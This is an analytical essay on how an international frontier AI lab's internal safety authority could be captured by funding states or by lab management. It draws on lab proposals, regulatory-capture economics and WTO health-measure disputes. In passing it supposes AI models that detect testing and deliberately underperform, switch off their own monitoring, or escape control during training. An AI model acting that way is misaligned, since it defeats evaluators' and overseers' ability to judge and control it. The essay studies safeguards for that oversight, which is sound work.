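# How an International AI Lab's Safety Authority Could Be Captured by Member States or by Lab Management

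## The proposed lab, its safety authority and the two routes of capture

An international frontier AI lab is a proposed institution that several governments would jointly fund, own and oversee. It would develop frontier AI systems, meaning those at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Private companies do most of this work today. Advocates hope a joint lab would slow the race between companies and between countries, or keep any one government from controlling the technology. European advocates also want Europe to have its own AI industry.

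Such a lab would need a safety authority, meaning a body inside the lab that can refuse or halt the training, internal use or release of a model on safety grounds. Member states and lab management both have ongoing reasons to pressure it. Member states are the governments that fund the lab and have votes on its governing board. Lab management is the director-general and the executives who run research, schedule and staff.

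No such lab is operating yet. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's communiqué, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), presents it as a public-private initiative for "sovereign" European research. The planned lab would work on frontier models with initial funding of just over €1 billion, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as its expected start. By late September 2026, 22 political leaders had also endorsed a call for UN members to explore a different kind of institution, which would inspect labs run by others. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that it would set standards, enable verification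 and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

### What the proposals give their safety body

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the most sweeping proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*: one highly secure facility, established by treaty, and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do what people can do across all or nearly all cognitive work.) The facility would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, then slowly extend their abilities. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. The scheme depends on that decision to stop, yet the paper doesn't say who would make it, who would judge the proof, how the member states would vote or who would check the lab's director. It does specify that scientists would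 sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of imprisonment, which would leave outsiders little chance of learning that a stop was overdue.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) sets out a more concrete plan, with a draft treaty attached. Its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, calls the note closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The plan is based on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Nine founding states would hold votes in proportion to their equity, with 52% for the United States, and would contract development out to one or more companies. The states would need a two-thirds majority to choose the contractor, set limits on the values that developers may train into a model, and decide when to deploy the model or release its weights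 (the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run it). They would also set a "responsible scaling policy", a document that ties each increase in capability to safety measures.

The proposal includes no separate safety body. The draft treaty defines a safe model partly as one that has gone through extensive testing, but it doesn't specify who would do the testing. The only expert committee it mentions would decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the datacentres, but these are there in case the United States tries to seize the machines, and the treaty doesn't tie their use to any finding about safety. The lab's management would be part of the contractor, and the note says very little about how anyone would supervise the contractor's executives from day to day.

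*Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), does provide for experts. It takes its name from the physics laboratory near Geneva and asks for €30 to €35 billion over three years, about thirty times EFAI's opening budget. A board of national political representatives would govern the institution. Two independent expert boards would report to it in an advisory role, one on whether the institution keeps to its mission and the other on scaling and deployment. Management would have full autonomy over daily decisions, while the political board would keep the final word on strategy, including approval of the Safety and Security Framework, which sets the protections a model needs at each level of capability. Management would draft the framework with the scaling and deployment board, and that board and the institution's director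 of security would then make sure everyone follows it.

CFG argues for putting politicians openly at the top because AI is already a political matter, and a board that appeared neutral would invite "backdoor influence". The argument has some force, since a government that votes openly at least leaves a record. But a seat on the board does not stop a government from also trying to influence the experts who advise the board, and CFG itself warns that states with a large say over programme funding might favour their own industries.

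The clearest example of state control over a technical body is a draft treaty that would not create a lab. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting work towards AI far beyond human ability. A technical body would track chips, monitor their use and propose changes to the limits on training. It would answer to an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, and either country could veto any of the body's decisions. The Council would appoint the body's director-general for four years and could recall that person. In an emergency, the director-general could change certain limits at once, for example by lowering the amount of computation allowed in a training run, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either country could therefore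 end an emergency restriction by withholding its approval.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that no agreement can work without those two countries, and that its rules have to reflect this. Forethought gives much the same reason for the American majority. These designs therefore leave the final decision to states mainly to get powerful states to join. Whether that is worth it depends on how often states would use that power for something other than safety.

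Only one of the main proposals gives experts a binding veto, and it is for a national project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the US government takes direct control of AGI development and asks how to make that less dangerous. An act of Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts that could approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new scale, as well as particular internal uses of it. Board members would have the same access to datacentres, information and personnel as on-site contractors. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage, and an internal audit team would examine how well the project manages it. The President could order an immediate halt, and the board would decide whether training resumes after an emergency pause.

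It is uncertain how much of this would work in an international lab. Hastings-Woodhouse looks to American nuclear safety bodies for appointments. The President nominates their members and the Senate confirms them, and for one of these bodies the law also limits how many seats a single party may hold. A joint lab would have no Senate to confirm members, so the governments that vote in the governing board would most likely also pick the experts, unless the founding treaty gave that job to someone else.

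EFAI, the newest design, does not appear to fill the gap. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes a consortium of states that would pool computing capacity and act as the lab's shareholder, while the lab recruits researchers, chooses projects and divides the computing time among them. An advisory committee is to help select the leadership, the first scientific directions and the rules for sharing public resources, but its announced tasks do not include stopping a training run.

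Advice alone may not be enough to restrain the lab. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear non-proliferation, the boards that approve research on human subjects, and export controls, and concludes that recommendations and voluntary guidelines consistently fail to restrain strongly motivated actors. Three regimes are a small sample, and the paper credits even these with only partial success. Still, a frontier lab under pressure to deliver would be such an actor, and of the designs above, only the national one would bind it on the basis of expert judgement.

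### An illustrative lab

The following lab is invented for illustration. Nine member states fund it and hold votes on its governing board, and a director-general runs it. The lab contains a five-person safety authority whose refusals bind the director-general. The governing board sets the level of risk the lab may accept, in writing and in advance, and the authority judges whether a given model stays within that level.

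The authority acts at checkpoints, which are fixed points at which work needs its approval. Each model has four, on the pattern that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes:

- before pre-training, the long main run in which a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of data;
- after pre-training, before the developers refine the model and add safety features;
- before internal use, for instance as an assistant in the lab's own research;
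- before wider permissions, such as access to more systems, data or computing power. Release to outside users counts as the widest permission of all.

Fixed points have a practical advantage. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* observes that its three regimes intervene where control remains possible and do not restrict knowledge. Non-proliferation rules, for example, limit uranium enrichment but not the study of uranium chemistry. Three of the four checkpoints come before anyone outside the lab uses the model, because a spy could steal a model that only the lab's staff use, and a sufficiently capable model might escape control before its training is complete.

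At each checkpoint, the lab's technical teams present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The burden of proof is on the developers, so work stops if they cannot make the case, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous. Other industries have similar rules. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that American reactor designers must show that the expected frequency of a large-scale core meltdown is less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no settled figure of that kind or method for estimating one.

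Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority vote to pass a checkpoint. If that means two thirds, four of the five members must agree, so any two can delay the work. Someone who wants an approval must win over four members or control what all five read.

### Capture by states and capture by management

Capture occurs when a party that the authority should be independent of repeatedly bends the authority's decisions towards its own interest. The idea comes from the study of regulators and the industries they supervise. By this definition, a single bad decision is not capture, and neither is a decision that happens to suit somebody who did nothing to bring it about. Capture can involve bribery but does not have to, and the authority's members may not notice it.

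Member states can improperly influence the authority in two ways. In obstruction, a state uses a safety objection to delay or block work for reasons other than safety. For example, if a company based in one of the nine states sells a competing model, that state's government might press the authority for one more round of tests at the third checkpoint, and then for another. In shielding, a state tries to keep the authority from examining, reporting or stopping something the state wants. A government whose armed forces are waiting for a particular capability might insist that its own officials test it in private.

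Management has no vote on the governing board, but its teams write the safety case, and it holds the test results, sets the calendar and works every day with the people who judge its work. It can win the authority over because both sides want the lab to succeed, because the authority sees mostly what management shows it, and because a refusal is much more disruptive a week before a deadline than a year before. CFG's blueprint creates an opening of this kind by having the board and management draft the rulebook together. There are good reasons for this, since the people who run the research know the most about it, but the board would then have to hold management to rules that management helped write.

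Management will usually want the safety authority to give approval quickly, while a state may want it to refuse, delay or stay silent. A safeguard against one route of capture can therefore make the other easier. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, which makes it hard for management to bury a warning. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes in a footnote that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project "under the guise of safety concern". The design would therefore require senior sign-off for any pause longer than about an hour, which gives part of the decision back to senior staff.

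The two routes can also merge. For its first fifteen years the real Intelsat had as its manager COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60% of the votes, and its President appointed three of COMSAT's fifteen directors. A safety authority in that position would have met the same country in the boardroom and in the manager's office. (Important decisions did need some allied votes, and members in fact took most decisions unanimously.)

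Capture would do more damage in a joint lab than in an industry with many developers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that frontier AI has no single centre of control, and recommends several partly independent centres that watch one another. The worldwide monopoly that Hausenloy and colleagues want would merge many of those centres into one lab. If that lab's safety authority were then captured, no rival developer would remain whose practices could reveal its failings by comparison.

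### What is not capture

A safety authority can be wrong without having been captured. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and a model may deliberately underperform so that its evaluators underestimate its capabilities. Five conscientious people could read the results and make a terrible mistake by approving internal use. That would be an honest error, but it would be capture by management if management knew of the problem and left it out of the safety case. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so the outcome alone cannot show which one occurred.

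Legitimate political control is harder to distinguish from capture. Governments pay for the lab and answer to their citizens, so it would be odd to call it capture whenever they get their way. Drawing on a 1983 report of the US National Research Council, Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment means describing the size of a risk as accurately as possible, while risk management means deciding what to do about it, which involves value judgements about trade-offs. Suppose the nine states have accepted one chance in 10,000 that a model escapes control during a year of internal use. If they vote openly to accept one in 1,000 because a rival country is catching up, they may be reckless, but they are exercising political control. It is capture if one of them repeatedly persuades the authority to write "one in 10,000" when its own staff estimate one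 in 1,000.

The two tasks are not always easy to separate. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that worry about competitors can unintentionally shift an expert's tolerance for risk, and the 1983 report stopped short of recommending separate staffs for the two tasks because they might stop talking to each other. An estimate of one in 10,000 would also be uncertain enough that an honest expert could move it a little.

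A refusal can be ordinary caution rather than obstruction, even though it always benefits somebody, if only the lab's competitors. In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than existing ones, and inferred that pauses would probably be necessary. An authority that applied the standard honestly might therefore refuse quite often, so a long run of refusals is weak evidence that a state has captured it. A long run of approvals is also weak evidence of capture by management, because the models may have been safe enough.

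A better test is whether the authority would have decided the same way on the same evidence if a different party had stood to gain. If it objects to a model that threatens one state's industry but would not have objected to a similar model that threatened no one's, something other than caution produced the objection. Making this comparison usually requires a series of decisions on similar models, with the evidence and reasons for each on file.

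## How a supervisor comes to serve those it supervises

Capture theory grew out of a question about who gains from regulation. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and that officials then run it mainly for the industry's benefit, whereas the conventional view was that the public benefited. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

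Stigler's argument starts from the fact that governments can compel people and companies cannot. An industry might want to use that power to obtain subsidies, weaken substitute products, fix prices or keep out new competitors. Keeping competitors out is often worth more than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not let a single new trunk airline start up by the time Stigler wrote. According to ProMarket (2021), voters put up with this because a compact group of producers organises more easily than a large, scattered group of consumers, an idea Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson. The producers can then pay for campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office. In a joint AI lab, an unsafe model could harm almost anyone, while management and nine governments are few and well organised.

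Stigler's study of truck weight limits offers the closest parallel to a safety authority. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and had a legitimate reason to, because heavy trucks damage roads. But railways were also losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with the railway by serving two or more railway stations, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one, even though the same load does the same damage to the road in both cases.

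Stigler then compared the states. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so trucks were less of a threat) and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fitted both concern for the roads and the railways' commercial interest. A state's obstruction of a rival's AI model could be hard to tell from caution for the same reason.

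The weak part of Stigler's claim is "as a rule", and a later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of his article's faults. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he holds that even rules that improve health or safety on balance can help large firms against small ones. American drug law, for example, requires proof that a new drug is safe and effective, which a big company can afford far more easily than a small one. That advantage doesn't show that the big company acquired the law.

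### A principal, a supervisor and an agent

Stigler was mostly concerned with why an industry would want to control its regulator. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) examines how people in a hierarchy collude. In his model, a principal wants work done but cannot observe it closely, and the agent who does the work knows more about it than the principal. A supervisor's job is to find out what the agent knows and report it to the principal. If the supervisor finds something the agent would rather keep quiet, the agent can offer the supervisor something in return for not reporting it.

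In the illustrative nine-state lab, the governing board would be the principal, the safety authority the supervisor and lab management the agent. The authority is useful to the board because it knows more than the board does, which also makes it worth capturing. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) traces capture to officials being better informed than the politicians they answer to, which gives them discretion they can use to favour an interest group.

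Suppose a test shows that a new model can switch off its own monitoring. If the authority reports the result, management loses a release. Call the amount that management gains from silence S. Management would spend up to S on influence, but not all of that reaches the authority's members as a benefit. Cash is illegal, and the alternatives (a hint of a future job, a research budget, an invitation) are worth less to the person who receives them than they cost the giver. Call the value to the supervisor of each unit spent k, a number below 1. The most that management can offer is then worth k times S, so the condition for preventing the deal is:

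**value of honesty to the supervisor ≥ k × S**

If S is 100 and k is 0.2, honesty must be worth at least 20. The value of honesty here includes everything a member would lose by hiding the finding, such as pay, reputation and self-respect. The units are arbitrary, and nobody has measured k for an AI lab. The formula is useful because it separates safeguards that people tend to group together.

| Change | S | k | Honesty must be worth at least |
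|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Members may not work for the lab for several years after leaving the authority, and management has no say over their pay | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| The lab splits one large release into stages, so that less depends on each approval | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |

A ban on later employment lowers k because it destroys the value of a favour that management could offer. It does not change S, so management wants the approval as much as before and will look for favours that the ban does not cover. Smaller stages lower S, so they help even against favours that nobody thought to ban.

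Tirole recommends lowering S by giving officials less discretion. He compares two kinds of government contract. Under a fixed price, the contractor keeps whatever it saves, so a regulator who misreports the contractor's costs can make it rich. If the government reimburses costs instead, the report matters much less and there is little reason to influence it, but the contractor also has little reason to economise. A safety authority could likewise follow a rule such as "no internal use of any model that fails this test". A member who only applies a rule has fewer favours to offer. The drawback is that the rule may be a bad one for the next model, because frontier models often differ from earlier ones in ways that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

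The other way to satisfy the condition is to make honesty worth more. If a member who hides a finding has a one-in-four chance of exposure, the penalty must be at least 80 to make honesty worth 20. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty must be at least 200. Reputation can help, but Tirole notes that it depends on future employers seeing an official's performance and learning about the official's ability from it. This is difficult for a safety authority because employers can see that it delayed a release but can't see a disaster it prevented.

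Rewarding the authority for each hazard it finds is an obvious fix, but it could discourage the authority from investing in detection. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) found this problem in *Both Eyes Open*, which models private regulators that inspect AI companies. The companies can see how much a regulator invests in detection, and they behave more safely when it invests a lot. A regulator that depends on bounties for unsafe behaviour therefore earns less as it becomes a better deterrent, so it stops investing. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Someone else must then be able to discover the miss, and they accept that governments would have to keep a strong monitoring capacity of their own. In a joint lab, bounties would also have the drawback of paying members to object.

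Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont extended the model to politics, where several groups try to influence the same agency. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), they conclude that a group has more power when it benefits from regulation that leaves politicians poorly informed about the industry. An official can help such a group by keeping quiet about what he knows. A group that wants the facts to come out has less to gain from influence, because an honest official would reveal them anyway. In the working-paper version, they reject the view, roughly Stigler's, that regulation goes to whichever group would pay the most for it.

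*A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (2010) argues that Tirole's original article contains an error. The condition above does not depend on the article's full solution, because it only compares what a supervisor gains and loses by hiding a finding.

### Capture without a bargain

In the model, the supervisor recognises a bad finding and then decides whether to hide it. James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) describes how officials can come to serve an industry without making any such decision. Kwak wanted to explain why American financial regulators so often shared the banks' view of the world before the 2008 crash, and he thought bribes and job offers explained only part of it.

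Kwak's "cultural capture" works through identity, status and relationships. Regulators more readily accept positions from people they see as members of their own group, defer to people they consider more successful or intelligent, and give the benefit of the doubt to people they know. This can happen even when the industry's arguments are sound. It matters most when the evidence is technical and inconclusive, because an official who cannot settle a question on its merits will rely on their opinion of the person making the case.

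A safety authority inside an AI lab would be exposed to all of these influences. Its members would probably have trained in the same university departments as the lab's researchers and read the same papers. Some of the researchers would be famous. After two years in the same building, a member would know which researchers had a sick child and whose careers depended on the current training run. If the evidence about that run were ambiguous, the member might sincerely find the reassuring interpretation more convincing.

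The condition for preventing collusion is of little help when a member sincerely believes that a finding is harmless. That member is not being dishonest by leaving it out, so a larger reward for honesty changes nothing. Tirole comes close to this point in a 1993 paper when he discusses professional norms. He observes that lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission stress the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, and suggests that both may want to impress future colleagues in their own profession. If most good jobs for an AI evaluator are at AI companies, the evaluator has a reason to think like one of their employees, even if no company has offered anything.

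The safeguards here concern who sits on the authority and whom its members spend time with. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes expert groups that would respond to reports of danger from AI companies. The groups would include government evaluators, academics and other outsiders, along with technical staff from the labs who would rotate through and step aside where they had a conflict of interest. Mehta would also weight hours of safety testing by the tester's independence and access. An hour with access only to a model's answers would count for a fifth of an hour with access to its internals. Mehta says the fractions are placeholders, but they illustrate a real difficulty, since the outsiders least likely to share management's outlook often have the least access.

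### Hiding a hazard and asserting one

These theories concern companies, regulators and government contractors, so applying them to an international AI lab is an extrapolation. Doing so shows a difference between the two routes of capture that the original models had no reason to consider. Management wants the safety authority to hide a real hazard. A member state wants the same when it is shielding, but when it is obstructing, it wants the safety authority to assert a doubtful hazard.

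Requiring every objection to rest on hard evidence, such as a logged test failure, would do more to stop a state that wants a refusal than to stop management that wants an approval. A supervisor can hide hard evidence but cannot invent it, so a state could not obtain a refusal merely by persuading two members to express concern. But the rule would not help against concealment. If the log of a failed test never reaches the authority, or the authority leaves it out of its ruling, any remaining doubts will look unsupported, and the rule will help management.

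Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, gives one reason for optimism about hard evidence. In her model of a supervisor who monitors an agent's effort, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is hard information. But the principal has to set the right rewards for the evidence to come out. A governing board that bought a logging system and left the rewards alone would not get Kessler's result.

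In the illustrative lab, developers carry the burden of proof, so management cannot get approval through silence alone. It has to present a safety case, although it can still choose which tests to include. A state that wants to obstruct approval only has to persuade members to call the safety case unconvincing, and does not need to invent a hazard. Such a judgment is soft evidence, and almost any safety case for a frontier model will have gaps that an honest person could point to. Requiring hard evidence for refusals would stop states from using this tactic, but it would also put the burden of proof back on the people who suspect a danger.

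The supermajority rule also favours obstruction, because it makes a wrongful approval harder to buy and a wrongful refusal easier. Suppose that management stands to gain 100 from the approval of a model that all five members would honestly refuse. It needs four votes, so it can spend 25 on each, which at k = 0.2 is worth 5 to each member. Now suppose that a state stands to gain 100 by blocking a model that all five would honestly approve. It needs only two votes, so it can spend 50 on each, which is worth 10 to each member.

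A supervisor may also shield those it supervises by taking something in return for not looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish this from misreporting what supervision has found, and show that the principal can ignore deals not to look if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Tests of a frontier model for dangerous military uses are unlikely to meet that condition, since they may need classified knowledge, specialist staff and a lot of time. If a government persuaded the authority to skip them, there would be no suppressed result to discover later. To prevent such deals, the principal in Bac and Kucuksenel's model increases the difference between what it pays for a report with evidence and what it pays for an empty one. In the lab, this would again give members a reason to find fault.

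The standard model also assumes that the principal wants the truth, which poorly describes a governing board on which an obstructing or shielding state has a vote. Vafaï's *La collusion dans les firmes* extends the model to allow the supervisor to collude with the principal as well as with the agent, and finds that a firm may choose to deter only one of these kinds of collusion. A state acting through the board resembles Vafaï's colluding principal, except that it is one of nine, and the other eight may have different aims.

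### The proof that a charge of capture needs

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the volume that contains Kwak's chapter, set a demanding standard for proving that a regulator has been captured. The accuser must first say what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Many accusers show only that the industry liked the result.

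The first requirement would be easier to meet than usual in the illustrative lab, because its governing board sets the acceptable level of risk in writing. An accuser could compare the authority's decisions with that level and would not need a complete theory of the public interest. The last requirement, intent, would be harder to meet. An email from the director-general asking for a finding to be dropped would be enough, but two years of shared lunches would not, even if the lunches did more to change the authority's judgement. Cultural capture is therefore hard to fit into any definition that requires intent. The word "capture" seems right if management cultivates the authority's members on purpose. If the two groups grow closer without anyone planning it, an investigation that looks for a culprit will not find one, though the outcome may be just as dangerous.

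Carpenter's earlier paper, *Protection without Capture* (2004), explains how a regulator can make decisions that favour established producers even though none of them has influenced it. The paper models a regulator, with drug approval as the main example, that learns about a new product as evidence comes in and weighs the harm from delay against the damage that a bad approval would do to its own reputation. Similarly, if an authority approved a team's tenth model faster than its first, the speed alone would not show whether the authority had learned how reliable the team's tests were or had grown fond of the team.

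One objection to comparing the safety authority with a regulator is that a drug agency is separate from the companies it supervises, whereas the authority would be part of the lab. It would share the lab's budget and purpose, and its members would have to work closely with researchers to understand what they were building. Much of what looks like capture in an outside regulator would be ordinary cooperation inside the lab.

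The objection weakens the comparison with Stigler, who described industries that wanted a government's power to coerce their rivals. It weakens the comparisons with Tirole and Vafaï less, because Tirole's 1985 paper is about hierarchies in general and Vafaï's subject is collusion inside firms. The lab can also limit cooperation by stating in advance that the authority may help researchers design a test but may not let them decide whether the result is reported. The main problem with an embedded body is that k is likely to be higher, because a colleague can do an official a favour every day with hardly any effort, while an outside company has to make a special effort to do one.

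### Capture in AI policy

Most of the evidence on capture in AI concerns companies and national governments. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asking what capture would look like there and how companies might bring it about. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, information management in nine, and media capture and cultural capture through status in seven each. These counts measure what the experts worried about in 2024 rather than how often each channel worked, and American policy has changed a good deal since then.

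*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether companies use public comments to swamp officials with technical material, which is often called information capture. The study counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American government notices about AI. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were swamping officials. The paper finds little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, but adds that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Citation counts also do not measure which comments officials believed. In any case, an authority inside a lab would learn most of what it knows from management's files and meetings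 rather than from a public register of comments.

Another worry is that the overseer itself may be the danger. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the future needs protection "from the threat of law". He expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and warns that governments enforce such rules selectively. He therefore argues that new laws for each new technology would entrench established firms and suppress experiments. He would rather judges apply general law on harm, contract and fraud as cases arise. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also distrusts a central government regulator. He proposes that several private bodies, authorised by government, compete to certify AI developers.

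Neither alternative transfers well to a joint lab. Courts mostly act after somebody has been harmed, which is too late if a model escapes during training, and a lab with one safety authority has no competing certifier to turn to. Dickinson's suspicion of the overseer still applies, and the model makes it precise. Few people will go to much trouble to influence a purely advisory body, because its opinion is worth little to anyone. If the body can stop a training run, S rises for management, for a shielding state and for an obstructing one. If a binding veto raised S from 100 to 500 while k stayed at 0.2, honesty would have to be worth 100 to each potential target, up from 20. A treaty that gave the authority a veto but left its members' pay, careers and sources of information unchanged would make the authority more powerful and easier to capture.

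## How a member state can use a safety objection against a rival

A state that wants to hold up the lab's work first needs the power to block it. Forethought's Intelsat-based plan shows who would have that power. It gives the United States 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them, or just under 2% each on average. Other countries and companies could buy 23% of the equity, and countries that keep to the project's rules would share the last 10%. Major decisions, including deploying a model, need two thirds of the vote. The United States can therefore block any of them alone, because everyone else together holds at most 48%. The other eight founders cannot block a decision even if they vote together, because blocking takes more than a third of the vote.

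The plan's summary adds a second condition, that two thirds of the founders must also agree. Six of the nine would have to vote in favour, so any four could block a decision, even four small ones with about 7.5% of the votes between them. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this condition out, which could let the United States pass major decisions alone as well as block them. Companies can buy equity but get no votes. If they bought 22 of the 23 points on offer, and the treaty counted only the votes that countries hold, the United States would have 52 votes out of 78, which is exactly two thirds.

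Halting a training run is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably decide it, and the United States holds a majority of the votes. The other founders might be able to stop a model's deployment, but they could not outvote the United States to stop its training.

In the illustrative lab, by contrast, member states do not vote on individual models, and two of the safety authority's five members can delay a model. Suppose a state can also file a formal veto request, which the authority must answer. (The number of states that should have to support a request is a separate choice with its own drawbacks.) A state that wants to obstruct a model then needs a persuasive objection more than votes.

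### From motive to delay

Suppose the lab has built a model that writes and repairs software, and management asks the authority to approve its release to outside users. A company in one member state sells a competing product. If the release were delayed, each of the nine states would lose 10 units of benefit, but the company's home state would also gain 30. The home state would come out 20 ahead, while the nine as a group would lose 60. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Olson and Stigler described.

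A member state that wants to delay a model because it competes with a company at home cannot give that as its reason, so it looks for a hazard that nobody can rule out. One good choice is the possibility that the model deliberately underperforms in tests, because a harmless model and a deceptive one could produce the same reassuring results. The state's officials then ask for more study, which sounds more modest than a refusal and is often reasonable. When the extra tests find nothing, the officials point out that the developers have since updated the model, so the results no longer apply. If each round of tests takes eight weeks, three rounds give the company 24 weeks to sign up customers without anyone voting to reject the model.

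A member state can use safety objections to obstruct a rival without lying. Some of its officials may be sincerely worried, and each request would look like caution on its own. To tell obstruction from caution, the authority would have to compare the request with what the same state does elsewhere, a kind of comparison trade lawyers have made for thirty years.

### The trade rules on health measures

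Governments have good reasons to keep diseased animals and contaminated food out of their countries. They also have farmers and fishermen who would like less foreign competition. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, usually called the SPS agreement, tries to permit health measures without permitting protectionism. (Sanitary measures protect people and animals, and phytosanitary measures protect plants.) It has bound members of the World Trade Organization since 1995. The rules that matter most here are these:

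- **Article 2.2:** a state may apply a measure only as far as health requires, must base it on scientific principles, and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence.
- **Article 2.3:** a state may not discriminate arbitrarily between countries with similar conditions, itself included, or use a measure as a disguised restriction on trade.
- **Article 5.1:** a state must base its measure on an assessment of the risks.
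- **Article 5.5:** a state may not aim for arbitrarily different levels of protection in different situations, if the difference results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
- **Article 5.6:** a measure may not restrict trade more than the state's chosen level of protection requires.
- **Article 5.7:** where the evidence is insufficient, a state may act provisionally, but it must look for the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.
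- **Annex C:** a state must complete its approval procedures without undue delay, and must treat imports no worse than similar domestic products.

Each state may choose its own level of protection, even a very high one. The agreement restricts protection that lacks evidence, or that a state demands only where it suits a domestic industry.

### What the judges decided

A WTO dispute begins when one state formally asks another for talks. If the talks fail, a panel hears the case, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body. WTO members then adopt the result. The table shows how long each dispute took, from the request for talks to the adoption of the result.

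| Dispute | Complaining states | Measure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australia – Salmon* | Canada | Ban on uncooked salmon | October 1995 to November 1998 (3 years 1 month) |
| *EC – Hormones* | United States, Canada | Ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle | January 1996 to February 1998 (2 years 1 month) |
| *Japan – Apples* | United States | Orchard rules against a plant disease | March 2002 to December 2003 (1 year 9 months) |
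| *EC – Biotech* | United States, Canada, Argentina | Stalled approvals of genetically modified crops | May 2003 to November 2006 (3 years 6 months) |
| *Korea – Radionuclides* | Japan | Food bans and tests after Fukushima | May 2015 to April 2019 (3 years 11 months) |

The salmon case gives the fullest account of how to recognise protectionism. Australia had required heat treatment for imported salmon since 1975, which in practice let in only smoked and canned salmon. According to the Government of Canada's *Australia*, the stated reason was to keep foreign diseases away from Australian salmon. Yet Australia admitted live ornamental fish and herring for use as bait, and the evidence before the panel suggested that these were at least as likely as salmon to bring in disease.

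The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the panel's view that three "warning signals" pointed to a disguised restriction on trade. Australia's levels of protection differed between products for no good reason. The difference was large, since Australia banned the salmon and admitted the other products. And Australia had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The panel also noted that a 1995 draft report had recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions, while the final 1996 report recommended keeping the ban. Australia did not adequately explain the change, and the panel suspected pressure from the domestic salmon industry. The panel also doubted that Australia controlled the movement of salmon within the country as strictly as it controlled imports, though the Appellate Body gave this little weight. The Appellate Body based its conclusion on all these facts together, and the panel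 had stressed that neither the missing risk assessment nor the unexplained change could prove the case alone.

Australia had said that it wanted to reduce the risk to "very low levels" but not to zero, while its ban amounted to zero risk. The Appellate Body also held that judges must test a measure against the level of protection a state has announced, and may infer that level from the measure itself only if the state has not stated one clearly enough. By the same principle, if the illustrative lab's governing board has accepted a risk of one in 10,000, a single state should not be able to hold a model to a standard of zero.

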